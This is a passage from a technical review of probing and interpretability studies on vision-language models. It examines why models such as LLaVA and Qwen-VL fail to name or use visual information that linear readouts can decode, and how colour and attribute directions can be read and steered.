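VLMs also fail to use visual information in tasks that don't involve naming anything, so a missing name can't be the whole explanation. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six such tasks, including judging depth and finding the point in one image that corresponds to a marked point in another. The VLMs often performed near chance while their encoders did well.

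Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as readouts of the encoder, so the information was not lost after the encoder. Adding one, five or ten trainable vectors to the prompt brought small gains that soon levelled off. When the encoder, projector and language model were fine-tuned separately, fine-tuning the language model helped most. It also made the model less likely to give the answers it would tend to give without seeing the image.

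This is consistent with the finding that training the projector is sufficient for ImageNet. To name a hen, the model needs a link from the bird's appearance to a word, and a projector can supply that. But matching two points requires comparing image tokens with each other, and this has to happen in the language model because LLaVA's projector handles each patch separately.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, link these failures to names. They divided points on photographed objects into two groups: points on parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal, and points on parts without them, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. The model had to choose the matching point from four candidates in a second photograph. As a readout, Shahgir and colleagues directly compared the image tokens around the points and picked the most similar candidate.

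For Qwen3-VL-8B, the readout reached 68.6 per cent accuracy on named parts and the model's best answers reached 65.3, a gap of 3.3 points. On unnamed parts, the readout reached 61.6 per cent and the model 47.9, a gap of 13.7 points. The difference was larger for drawn shapes. The model's best accuracy was 99.9 per cent on circles, stars and other familiar shapes but 57.1 on random squiggles, where the readout reached 86.1. Asking the model to reason in words about the squiggles reduced its accuracy to 37.7 per cent, apparently because it produced misleading descriptions.

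The smallest InternVL3.5 model does not fit this explanation, because its gap was larger on named parts than on unnamed ones, though its direct answers were close to chance on both. But the training experiments support the explanation. Teaching models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes improved their matching, so a word helped even when it had no prior meaning. Fine-tuning on the matching task worked better, and Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models had then learned to compare shapes without using words.

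### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer VLMs name ImageNet objects much better than LLaVA-1.5 did. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several on 625 ImageNet classes. They let the models answer freely, then used a text encoder to match each answer to the closest class name, which is more lenient than exact string matching. They also relabelled the 31,250 images, because ImageNet's single labels are often incomplete or wrong. Under the new labels, 38 per cent of the images have more than one correct class.

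| Model and task | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B, free naming | 68.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, free naming | 70.9 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o, choosing from 1,000 names | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2, matching images to names | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1 | 90.0 |

With corrected labels, GPT-4o is within five points of SigLIP 2 when it can choose from the full list. Subtracting the 2024 results from these figures would not measure progress, because the scoring here is more lenient and the 625 classes leave out most of the wildlife that is hard to tell apart, though they still include dog breeds. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so the best current models probably do better than the table shows.

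VLMs have improved at harder distinctions but still trail their vision encoders. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested 15 VLMs on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. They gave the models five options per image, with the wrong options as confusable as possible. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 59.3 per cent and Molmo 68.4, while the CLIP encoder that both models use reached 86.7. Qwen2-VL scored 87.9, 4.6 points below its own, stronger encoder.

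Ghosh and colleagues then rebuilt LLaVA step by step to find what causes such differences. Four changes each added about five points: training the projector on captions before instruction tuning, replacing Vicuna with a newer language model, using a better encoder, and training the language model on the captions as well. Together they raised accuracy from 52.8 to 73.4 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of Qwen2-VL's remaining lead to its pretraining on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with at most about 400 million in their own experiments. This explanation agrees with the earlier evidence on class frequency, but they did not test training at that scale.

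In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs still perform worse than models designed for fine-grained recognition on a benchmark drawn from 13 datasets. They also found that mixing general and fine-grained instruction data let models learn fine categories without losing their general abilities, much as Zhang and colleagues had found with ImageNet.

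### Whether the model holds the class or the probe learned it

A model might represent "Norwich terrier" as a class and fail to use it. Or its activations might contain only the details that distinguish the breed, such as ear shape and coat texture, and the probe might learn from its labels that these details belong together. Either would produce high probe accuracy and poor naming.

The probe has a large advantage in training. It is trained on more than a thousand labelled photographs for a typical ImageNet class, while some of the class names appeared fewer than ten times in LLaVA-1.5's training data. After its projector was fine-tuned on the same labels, the model named 85.7 per cent of the images correctly, which was higher than the probe's accuracy on the original model. Control tasks with random labels don't correct for this advantage, because they measure memorisation, and a probe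 can learn a visual boundary between classes without memorising examples.

Readouts that need fewer labels are stronger evidence that the model itself groups images by class. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, used about 20 labelled examples per class. For each attention head, their method averages the output at the last token over each class's examples. It then assigns a new image to the class whose average is closest in direction to the head's output for that image. The method keeps the 20 heads that classify the examples best and combines their predictions by vote. The table compares this vote with the models' own answers.

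| Dataset | LLaVA-OneVision-7B answers | Its attention heads | Qwen2-VL-7B answers | Its attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 options | 92.5 | 97.5 | 84.4 | 97.6 |
| Flowers, 4 options | 83.2 | 99.6 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| CUB birds, 4 options | 85.3 | 97.5 | 93.2 | 98.7 |

Averaging 20 examples leaves much less room to learn a complicated boundary than training a probe on all of ImageNet does, so the images of a class must already lie close together in the outputs of these heads. But with so few options, the classes may be easy to separate by general appearance, and the labels are still used to choose which heads to keep.

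The point-matching readout of Shahgir and colleagues requires no training and uses labels only to pick the best layer. It still beat the models' answers, so a trained probe can't explain every gap between a readout and a model's answers. The result shows that the activations preserve visual similarity, which isn't the same as representing a class.

A similar gap appears with text alone. Tan and colleagues found that probes on a language model's activations placed species in their taxonomy significantly better than the model's own answers did, even when the input gave only the lowest-level name. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from how language models answer questions about categories, although these probes too were trained on labels for every level of the taxonomy.

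It is reasonable to say that the model represents common object classes, since it can usually name them too. For rare breeds and car models, there is better evidence that the model encodes distinguishing visual details than that it represents the class but fails to name it. Still, the improvement from scoring class names shows that the model could connect some of the knowledge missing from its answers to words.

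Zhang and colleagues could test this further with data they already have. They report how naming accuracy depends on a class's frequency in LLaVA's training data, but not how probe accuracy does. If the probe reads rare classes as well as common ones, its accuracy depends little on whether the model learned their names. CLIP's accuracy does not vary with these frequencies, which suggests that the probe's would not either.

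## How decodability changes with layer and token position

How early a probe can decode the object in a picture from a LLaVA model seems to depend on the token position. Rajaram and colleagues could read the ImageNet class from image tokens throughout LLaVA-NeXT's backbone. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes on question tokens in three other LLaVA models, and accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers. The difference may arise because the class is present at the image positions from the start, but the model has to move it to the text positions.

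### How the class reaches the question

Before the first layer, each question position holds only the embedding of its word. If every picture comes with the same question, these vectors are identical for a hen and a pizza, and a probe on them can only guess. Information about the picture can arrive only through attention. One attention head adds

$$\sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, W_{OV}\, h_j$$

to position $t$, where $A_{tj}$ is the weight on position $j$ and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The class becomes readable at $t$ once heads put enough weight on image tokens and copy the directions that distinguish the classes.

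A question token may receive a faint signal about the image well before a probe can detect it. Suppose the image tokens for hens and dogs differ by 10 units in some direction, and an attention head puts 2 per cent of its attention on them and copies that direction unchanged. The question token then differs by only 0.2 units between hens and dogs. If changes in the question's wording move it by several units, a probe with few training examples will probably miss the difference.

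*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traced how information moves through the model by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens and measuring the effect on the answer. Lower layers passed general information from the whole image to the question tokens. Later layers passed on the visual details relevant to the question, and still higher layers moved the combined information to the last token position.

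Probes at individual positions show a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed it on simple diagrams of labelled nodes joined by arrows. At the image positions, accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer. For most properties, accuracy at the question positions rose sharply at the words that named the relevant node or arrow, since the earlier text doesn't specify which one the question is about. Properties of the whole diagram, such as the number of arrows, were already readable at the first question token. The class of a photograph's main object is probably more like these, since the model can identify that object without the question.

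Decodability follows a different pattern for the answer to a question than for the class. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, when the label was the answer to a question about a document, probe accuracy on image tokens mostly stayed close to chance (50 per cent). Image tokens that precede a question can contain the relevant facts but not the answer. At the last token, accuracy was often low in early layers and much higher in later ones.

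Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, compared token positions without training a probe. For each photograph's activation at a given position, they found the 30 nearest neighbours among the other photographs and measured the share from the same class. With 100 animal classes, random neighbours would match about 1 per cent of the time. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the share stayed above 40 per cent at the image tokens. At the end-of-image token, it started at around 20 per cent and fell below 10 per cent in later layers.

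### How much the image tokens change

Accuracy at image positions may be flat because the backbone changes those vectors very little. *LatentLens* (2026) compared each token's activation in a frozen language model with that token's input vector. For text tokens, cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while image tokens changed only slightly.

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether the remaining changes matter. They replaced the image tokens at a later layer with the same tokens from an earlier one and let the model write a caption. The captions kept almost the same meaning however far apart the two layers were. When they did this with text tokens, the captions got steadily worse as the gap grew.

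Such swaps are weak evidence when the later layer is near the end of the model. If the last layers barely use the image tokens, replacing those tokens will have little effect even if they have changed a great deal. This is a real concern because when Rajaram and colleagues zeroed out LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed coherent.

A similar experiment on the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B supports that reading. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence (0 means no change). The divergence averaged 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. They take the small effect for image tokens as proof that the image representations hardly change. But copying the early image tokens into the middle layers instead gave a divergence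 of 0.89, even though the image tokens should have changed less by that point. This suggests that the middle layers rely on the image tokens more than the last layers do.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, measured something that bears on probes more directly: how well a single matrix predicts all the activations at one layer from those at the layer before. Suppose $h' = Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Any probe direction $w$ that works on $h$ then has an exact counterpart on $h'$:

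$$w \cdot h = (A^{-\top} w) \cdot h'$$

Mussabayev and Mussabayev found that the change in image and text tokens from one layer to the next is nearly perfectly linear in LLaVA-NeXT (a version built on the language model Mistral 7B) and in another VLM, OmniFusion. A class that is linearly decodable at one layer would therefore remain so at the next. For LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, the change became slightly less linear with depth.

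The text score means little, because the analysis covered only 1,563 text tokens from 16 examples. A matrix with 4,096 free weights for each output number can fit that many points almost exactly, whatever the layer does. The 21,964 image tokens are too many to fit automatically, but a high score is still partly expected because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Mussabayev and Mussabayev's result makes the flat curve for image tokens less surprising, but they didn't test for that curve directly because they didn't probe for classes.

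The language model adds some information to image tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to predict each image token's position in the picture. Accuracy was low in the first layers of the language model and peaked around layer 12 in a 7B LLaVA model, layer 13 in a 13B one and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. Object class, by contrast, is already easy to decode when the image tokens enter the language model.

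### Why late arrival might matter

Venhoff and colleagues ran their question-token probes to explain why VLMs often recall facts about an entity in a picture less accurately than their backbones do when the entity is named. They collected images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about the entities shown without naming them, such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?"

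The test used only images whose entity the VLM had correctly named in a separate prompt, so that failures of recognition would not count as failures of knowledge. The VLM then answered a question from the image, while its text-only backbone answered the same question with the name supplied. Each of 14 VLMs had 1,000 valid questions. The table gives the percentage correct for seven of them, with and without a prompt to write a few sentences of reasoning first. LLaVA-MORE uses the LLaVA design with Llama 3.1 8B as its backbone.

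| Model | Backbone, given the name | VLM, given the image | Backbone with reasoning | VLM with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 VLMs did worse than their backbones. Two Gemma 3 models tied, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did four points better. Native models have no separate backbone, so for them the comparison appears to be between giving the same model an image and giving it a name. Differences as small as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two points could be chance, but the LLaVA models' losses of 11 to 18 points are too large for that.

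But the losses may not all come from using an image. Fine-tuning changes the backbone and could have damaged some of its factual knowledge. Venhoff and colleagues also list Llama-2-7B-chat as the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas the standard version uses Vicuna 7B. If they tested the standard version, they compared it with a relative of its backbone. Giving each fine-tuned VLM the entity's name in text would resolve both problems, because the same model would be tested with the name and with the picture.

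### The two-hop account

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the losses to the order of the steps in a language model's factual recall. Earlier research on text-only models found that feed-forward networks in the early layers are responsible for much of this recall. When the prompt contains "Perito Moreno Glacier", these networks act on the tokens of the name and add related facts, such as "Argentina", to the residual stream. Later layers then carry the relevant fact to the last position.

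Recalling a fact about the glacier from a picture takes two steps, or hops. The model has to identify the glacier and then retrieve the fact. According to Venhoff and colleagues, LLaVA models complete the first hop only in the middle layers, too late to use the early layers that would have supplied the fact. The model may still name the glacier correctly, because naming it doesn't require a further lookup.

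To see which layers each model uses, they added noise to the entity's tokens, or to the image tokens in a VLM, and measured the divergence $L$ between the original and disturbed predictions. They then scored each attention and feed-forward sublayer at each position:

$$\text{score} = \left|\sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_d^{\text{noisy}}}\left(H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{noisy}}\right)\right|$$

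Here $H$ is the sublayer's output and $d$ runs over its dimensions. The score estimates how much restoring that output to its undisturbed value would change the predictions. This technique, attribution patching, takes much less computation than restoring every output in turn.

In all the text-only backbones, scores were high in early layers at the entity's tokens and in middle-to-late layers at the last token. When given images, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both locations, but the three LLaVA models used only the later one.

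The probe results are consistent with this division. For 50 ImageNet classes, probe accuracy at the question tokens rose sharply between the middle and late layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE, but was high at every layer in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

In a text-only model, the lookup happens at the tokens of the entity's name. The nearest equivalent in a VLM is the image tokens, where a probe can already find common object classes at the first layer. If the same holds for landmarks and other specific entities, the early layers already contain the information the first hop needs, but possibly in a form that Vicuna's early feed-forward networks, which learned to respond to words, cannot use. The question-token probes measure when the class reaches the text, so they don't test whether the early layers can use it at the image positions.

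### Restoring the missing facts

Venhoff and colleagues then tried to correct the LLaVA models' errors. For each model, they chose 100 questions that the VLM had answered wrongly and its backbone correctly. They recorded the outputs of the backbone's early feed-forward networks at the entity's name and inserted them into the VLM. Since an image has no tokens that correspond to the name, they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion should most favour the backbone's answer.

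On average, this recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy, compared with 16 per cent for randomly chosen positions. The result supports the claim that the early layers' output is missing and that later layers can use it. But the inserted vectors may already contain the fact. In that case, the repair supplies the answer to the second hop and does little to explain why the model failed to look it up.

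The comparison with random positions also favours the chosen ones, because the method picked the position that best promoted the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions. Venhoff and colleagues also reported the best-performing range of layers, which could raise the 35 per cent figure somewhat.

A more direct test of whether the entity is merely represented late at the image positions is back-patching, which copies the VLM's own image-token activations into earlier layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, activations from layers 6–16 were copied into layers 1–11 so that the early feed-forward networks could process a more developed representation. The same was done with other layers in the 13B model. Back-patching recovered only 13 per cent on average, no more than random insertion. If the entity were merely late at the image positions, one would expect back-patching to recover more.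 The weak result makes more sense if image tokens change little with depth, or if the entity takes a usable form mainly at text positions, which back-patching doesn't copy.

The reasoning prompts are another test of the account, because a VLM that first writes "This is the Perito Moreno Glacier" has the name in text, and its early layers can then look up facts about it as usual. Reasoning halved the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B and closed it for Pixtral-12B, but left it at 18 points for LLaVA-MORE and widened it for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers. It also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 15 points, although probing had shown no delay in that model. Reasoning evidently helps for other reasons too, so the gains don't show that a late first hop was the problem.

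### Ten photographs per class

Venhoff and colleagues trained their probes on only 500 photographs, about 10 per class, because they kept 80 per cent of their 2,500 for testing. With so few examples, a probe's accuracy on new photographs depends on how large the differences between classes are compared with other variation.

Each photograph came with its own question, and in early layers the average over the question tokens mostly reflects which words the question contains. Ten examples may not be enough to separate a weak class signal from the variation in wording. So the poor early accuracy is good evidence that the class isn't prominent at the question positions, but weaker evidence that it's absent. Training on several hundred photographs per class would show how much of the rise in accuracy in later layers remains.

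Some of the probes' accuracy might also come from the wording of the questions. GPT-4.1 wrote each question after seeing the class label, with instructions to vary the type of question. A question about where a breed was first used to herd sheep would narrow the options to a few dogs, even without the photograph.

Wording alone can't fully reveal the class, because the LLaVA probes did not do well in the early layers, where the words are already present. But a language model could infer the likely subject from several clues in the question by the middle layers, and probe accuracy would then rise late even without the image. Nobody has shown that this happened here. One could check by training the same probes on the questions with the photographs removed or swapped between classes, or by asking the same question about every photograph.

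### Dog breeds at the last token

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, showed the models photographs of dogs and asked, "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the breed from the activation at the last token, keeping only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer. Since the text never varied during training, the probes could learn the breed only from the picture.

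In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose slightly in layers 1 and 2, so some breed information reaches the last token well before the layers where Venhoff and colleagues' question-token probes became accurate on the same model. The probes differ in token position, classes, training data and wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

Yu and Lee then kept the probes fixed and changed the question in three ways. They replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "show" with "feature". They replaced "animal" with "plane", which changes the correct answer to no. They also asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. They divided the layers into four stages based on how these changes affected accuracy.

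| Stage in Yu and Lee's terms | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | 16–32 | 21–28 |

In the first four layers of LLaVA-1.5, the changes made little difference. In the middle layers, even a synonym lowered accuracy, by about 40 per cent at layer 13. Yu and Lee also give the second stage as layers 5–13, which would include this drop. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for the synonyms but stayed low for "plane". When they asked for 1 or 0, accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell. They infer that the model determines its answer in those layers and then prepares the specific word to output.

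The stages were nearly the same in LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B, with the peak for the 1-or-0 question in layers 10–15. This model uses about four times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5, was trained on more instruction data, and has a differently trained backbone, so none of these differences seems to affect the stages much.

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the breed has become less readable. Suppose rewording adds the same vector $\delta$ to the last token's activation $h$ for every photograph. The probe's scores become

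$$W(h + \delta) + b = (Wh + b) + W\delta.$$

The extra term $W\delta$ is the same for every photograph. It might add 5 to the score for "beagle" and nothing to the other scores, so the probe would call most of the dogs beagles. The differences between photographs would remain, and a probe trained on the new wording would work as well as the old one. The experiment therefore shows where wording changes the last token's activation in ways that affect the probe. One could distinguish a shift from a loss of information about the breed by subtracting the average activation for each wording, or by training a new probe on each wording.

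The stage names also go beyond what the probes measured. The model only had to recognise an animal, not identify its breed. Breed accuracy can show that "yes" and "no" questions produce different activations from about layer 14, which is consistent with a decision having formed by then. It doesn't show how the model reached the decision or that the reasoning happened in layers 12–15.

### Adapter models, native models and the amount of training

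Venhoff and colleagues found that the image class was decodable from early layers in one native model, Gemma-3-12B, and one adapter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so attaching an encoder to an already trained language model doesn't by itself delay decodability to later layers. They attribute the early decodability in Qwen2.5-VL to its very large amount of multimodal training. Yu and Lee instead attribute the shorter first stage in Qwen2-VL to the architecture of its backbone.

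Comparing the available models can't show which of these explanations is right, because the Qwen models differ from the probed LLaVA models in both respects. Probing LLaVA-OneVision-7B could help, since it combines a Qwen2 backbone with a LLaVA-style adapter. If the class became decodable at its question tokens only in late layers, the backbone probably wouldn't explain why this happens early in Qwen2.5-VL. A better test would be to probe one model repeatedly during multimodal training and see whether the rise moves to earlier layers.

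Models trained from scratch to generate both images and text show a different pattern. Serra and colleagues call only these models "native", which excludes Gemma 3. They studied Chameleon and Emu3, whose image encoders were not trained to match pictures with text. In both models, the image tokens gained some class information in the early layers and gradually lost it after layer 10. Class information became concentrated in the single token that marks the end of the image. In Chameleon-7B, the share of that token's nearest neighbours with the same class rose above 40 per cent after the first few layers and stayed high. In Emu3, it exceeded 25 per cent.

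The ability to generate images doesn't explain the difference, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images, and in both models the image tokens kept the most class information, as in LLaVA. Both build on pretrained language models and use encoders related to CLIP, so training from scratch and the choice of encoder remain possible causes. A probe that averages over image tokens would suit Janus, but it would miss much of the object information in Chameleon's later layers because it leaves out the one token where the class is easiest to decode.

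## Colours, positions and other concepts beyond object class

Linear readouts can also recover many concepts outside ImageNet's classes, such as an object's colour or its position in the image. How well they work depends on the concept, the token position and the number of labelled examples.

### Colour, material, shape and activity

In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of concept in Qwen3-VL-4B. They used photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, which labels each object with its name, a bounding box and attributes such as "yellow" or "metallic". They averaged the image tokens inside the box before the backbone's first layer, then trained a linear probe on these averages to choose among the four most common labels of each kind.

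With 16 examples per label, the probe was right 86.8 per cent of the time on object names, 80.3 on activities, 63.6 on materials, 55.0 on colours and 51.9 on shapes. Given the same four options, the model itself chose the right colour 90.0 per cent of the time.

The low colour score doesn't mean that the image tokens lack colour. The probe had only 64 examples in a space of 2,560 dimensions. It was a ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A feature that varies a lot between examples needs only a small weight to make a difference, so the penalty favours it. If the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression keeps a fraction

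$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

of the weight it would otherwise give a feature with variance $s^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose object identity has a variance of 100, colour has a variance of 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. The probe then keeps 91 per cent of the weight on identity but only 9 per cent of the weight on colour. If several of its yellow examples are taxis, it will partly learn to detect taxis and may miss a yellow shirt.

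De Senneville and colleagues give the same explanation for the result, that object identity is the most prominent information in the image tokens and a probe trained on few labels defaults to it.

### A probe made from the model's own answer

One method for finding the colour directions without many labels uses the backbone itself, which already turns image tokens into an answer to the question "Which word best describes the color of this object?" A linear function can approximate this nonlinear computation for small changes to the image tokens.

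The approximation uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If raising one input number by 0.01 raises an output number by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3. De Senneville and colleagues computed the Jacobian for a few images, with the object's average image token $\bar v$ as the input and the activation from which the model picks its next word, $f_q(\bar v)$, as the output. Their method, DaP for short, averages these matrices and scores each possible answer $t$ to the question $q$ as

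$$z_t = w_t^\top J_q\,(\bar v - \bar v_0), \qquad J_q = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f_q}{\partial \bar v}\right].$$

Here $w_t$ is the row for word $t$ in the output vocabulary matrix, and $\bar v_0$ is the average of $\bar v$ over the example images. The direction for "yellow" is therefore $J_q^\top w_{\text{yellow}}$. For questions with a one-word answer, the output comes from the second-to-last layer, where the approximation works better.

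The method leaves out the constant term of a full linear approximation because that term outweighed the evidence from the image. It made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver" whatever the picture showed. When the answer can be any word, the method uses the constant term only to shortlist 200 plausible words for an attribute. Without the shortlist, the top word for a yellow taxi can be "taxi" instead of "yellow".

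With the same 64 images, DaP reached 72.5 per cent on colour, compared with 55.0 per cent for the trained probe. With only one image per colour, it still reached 69.3 per cent. DaP also did better than the probe on material, shape and activity, but worse on object names, where it scored 78.7 per cent and the probe scored 86.8. DaP approximates the model's own answers, and the model named only 82.3 per cent of the objects correctly.

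DaP reads the same averaged image tokens as the trained probe and also uses one direction per colour. Its higher score therefore shows that colour is linearly decodable from those tokens, and that the trained probe had too few labels to find the directions. DaP can also read colours that were missing from its example images. On 27 such colours, its accuracy was 51.2 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for the model.

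The method doesn't strictly need labels, although the main test used them to choose images. With randomly chosen objects, accuracy was slightly higher on the four kinds of attribute but fell from 73.7 to 66.7 per cent on yes/no questions about 570 individual attributes, because random objects rarely have any given attribute.

Four other VLMs gave similar results for colour. The trained probe scored between 44.2 and 62.7 per cent and DaP between 62.0 and 74.2. Results for activity were less consistent. In Ministral 3 8B, the trained probe reached 69.5 per cent and DaP only 46.0.

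In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found evidence in three VLMs that a colour direction is more than a by-product of the objects that usually have that colour. They computed a vector for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape and compared every pair. Pairs with the same colour and pairs with the same shape formed separate clusters, and the vectors in both kinds of pair were more similar than those in pairs that shared neither. The same colour vector could also change the perceived colour of objects with different shapes.

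### What the linear approximation misses

DaP doesn't fully reproduce the model's answers. When any word was allowed, its top word matched the model's for about a third of objects on the attributes it had seen, and its top five words included the model's for about two thirds.

De Senneville and colleagues also list the five yes/no attributes on which the model most outperformed the best linear readout. The model was right at least 93 per cent of the time on each, while no linear method exceeded 67 per cent.

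| Attribute | Trained probe | DaP | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 51.4 | 59.5 | 93.2 |
| Black-haired | 58.5 | 61.0 | 93.9 |
| Laughing | 61.0 | 65.9 | 95.1 |
| Pale blue | 65.2 | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| Bright blue | 58.0 | 67.0 | 94.3 |

The first three concern a person's skin, hair or face, which may cover only a few image tokens. Averaging over the whole person could therefore dilute their signal. This explanation is less convincing for the two shades of blue, which often cover much of an object. The model may compute these distinctions nonlinearly, or 16 examples of each may be too few.

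Reading concepts through the vocabulary causes a different error, which is confusing two meanings of the same word. "Orange" is both a colour and a fruit. When the task was to name an object, DaP answered "orange" for 20 per cent of orange-coloured objects that weren't oranges, compared with 4 per cent for the model itself.

### Steering with the same directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, de Senneville and colleagues added the difference between two of them, such as "pink" minus "yellow", to the object's image tokens. The added vector was as long as the object's average image token. They asked the model a differently worded question and counted a success if the model's most probable next word was the target. The table gives the percentage of successes, and its headings give the number of example images per concept.

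| Concept | Trained probe, 256 | DaP, 1 | DaP, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 57.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Material | 50.7 | 76.5 | 82.2 |
| Shape | 42.8 | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Activity | 44.2 | 57.2 | 80.3 |
| Object name | 5.0 | 27.5 | 43.8 |

DaP has an advantage by design because, if the linear approximation were exact, its direction would raise the target's score relative to the original answer's more than any other edit of the same length. The experiment shows that the approximation holds well enough for large edits and different wording. Colour steering still succeeded 83.0 per cent of the time when the question was in Chinese, compared with only 11.7 per cent for object names.

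Object names were the easiest concept to decode with the trained probe and the hardest to change by editing the embedding. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that object identity takes up so much of the embedding that an edit of this size leaves most of the identity information in place.

They also measured side effects after setting each method's strength so that it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. When they steered individual yes/no attributes, the object's name changed in 4.7 per cent of cases with DaP and 16.8 per cent with the trained probe. Answers about unrelated attributes flipped in 2.6 per cent of cases with DaP and 6.2 per cent with the probe. For colour, material, shape and activity, where the trained probe had 256 examples per concept, the name changed in 8.7 per cent of cases with DaP and 10.9 per cent with the probe, a much smaller difference.

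### Presence and number

Photographs of yellow objects differ in many ways besides colour. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is on the road. They tested five VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two training variants. They trained each probe on 400 images per class at a fixed distance and tested it on images from a town that was not in the training set.

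They probed the average of the image tokens throughout the encoder, projector and backbone. In the backbone, they joined this average to the activation at the last token of the question. They also trained probes on the last token alone, after the final layer, to compare the probes with the model's answers.

Probes on the encoder's last layer detected the presence of a pedestrian or traffic barrel 5 metres away with 93.1 to 99.8 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell at 30 metres and beyond, where a barrel covers only 34 by 43 pixels of a 1,920-by-1,080 image. The backbone made up for some of this loss. In Ovis2.5-2B, chance-adjusted accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32 per cent between the backbone's first and last layers.

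Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the question helps the backbone by indicating what to look for. Since the image comes before the question, this help can reach only the last token.

Number was harder to decode: the encoder probes scored 61.3 to 74.4 per cent on images with zero to four pedestrians, against 20 by chance. At the last token, accuracy was 82.2 to 88.9 per cent. Barrels were easier to count, perhaps because they stood in a row while pedestrians could overlap. Chandhok and colleagues' probe had predicted the number of synthetic objects almost perfectly from LLaVA-NeXT's averaged projector output, so a probe's accuracy on number may depend as much on how the objects are arranged as on the model.

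Theodoridis and colleagues also applied their 5-metre probes to real street photographs without retraining, a check that the ImageNet probes lacked. Across the six models, accuracy was 81.5 to 97.6 per cent for the presence of a pedestrian and 61.5 to 90.4 per cent for the number of pedestrians, although the test for number used only 52 photographs. These probes therefore detect something more general than the simulator's graphics.

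### Position and orientation

Individual image tokens may encode an object's position or orientation, or only the arrangement of the tokens may reveal it. Averaging all the tokens together loses that arrangement. For example, if a truck's lit indicator light adds a vector $u$ to one image token, the overall average is the same whether the light is on the left or the right. If the left and right parts of the image are averaged separately, $u$ appears in only one of the averages, so a linear probe can easily learn which side the light is on.

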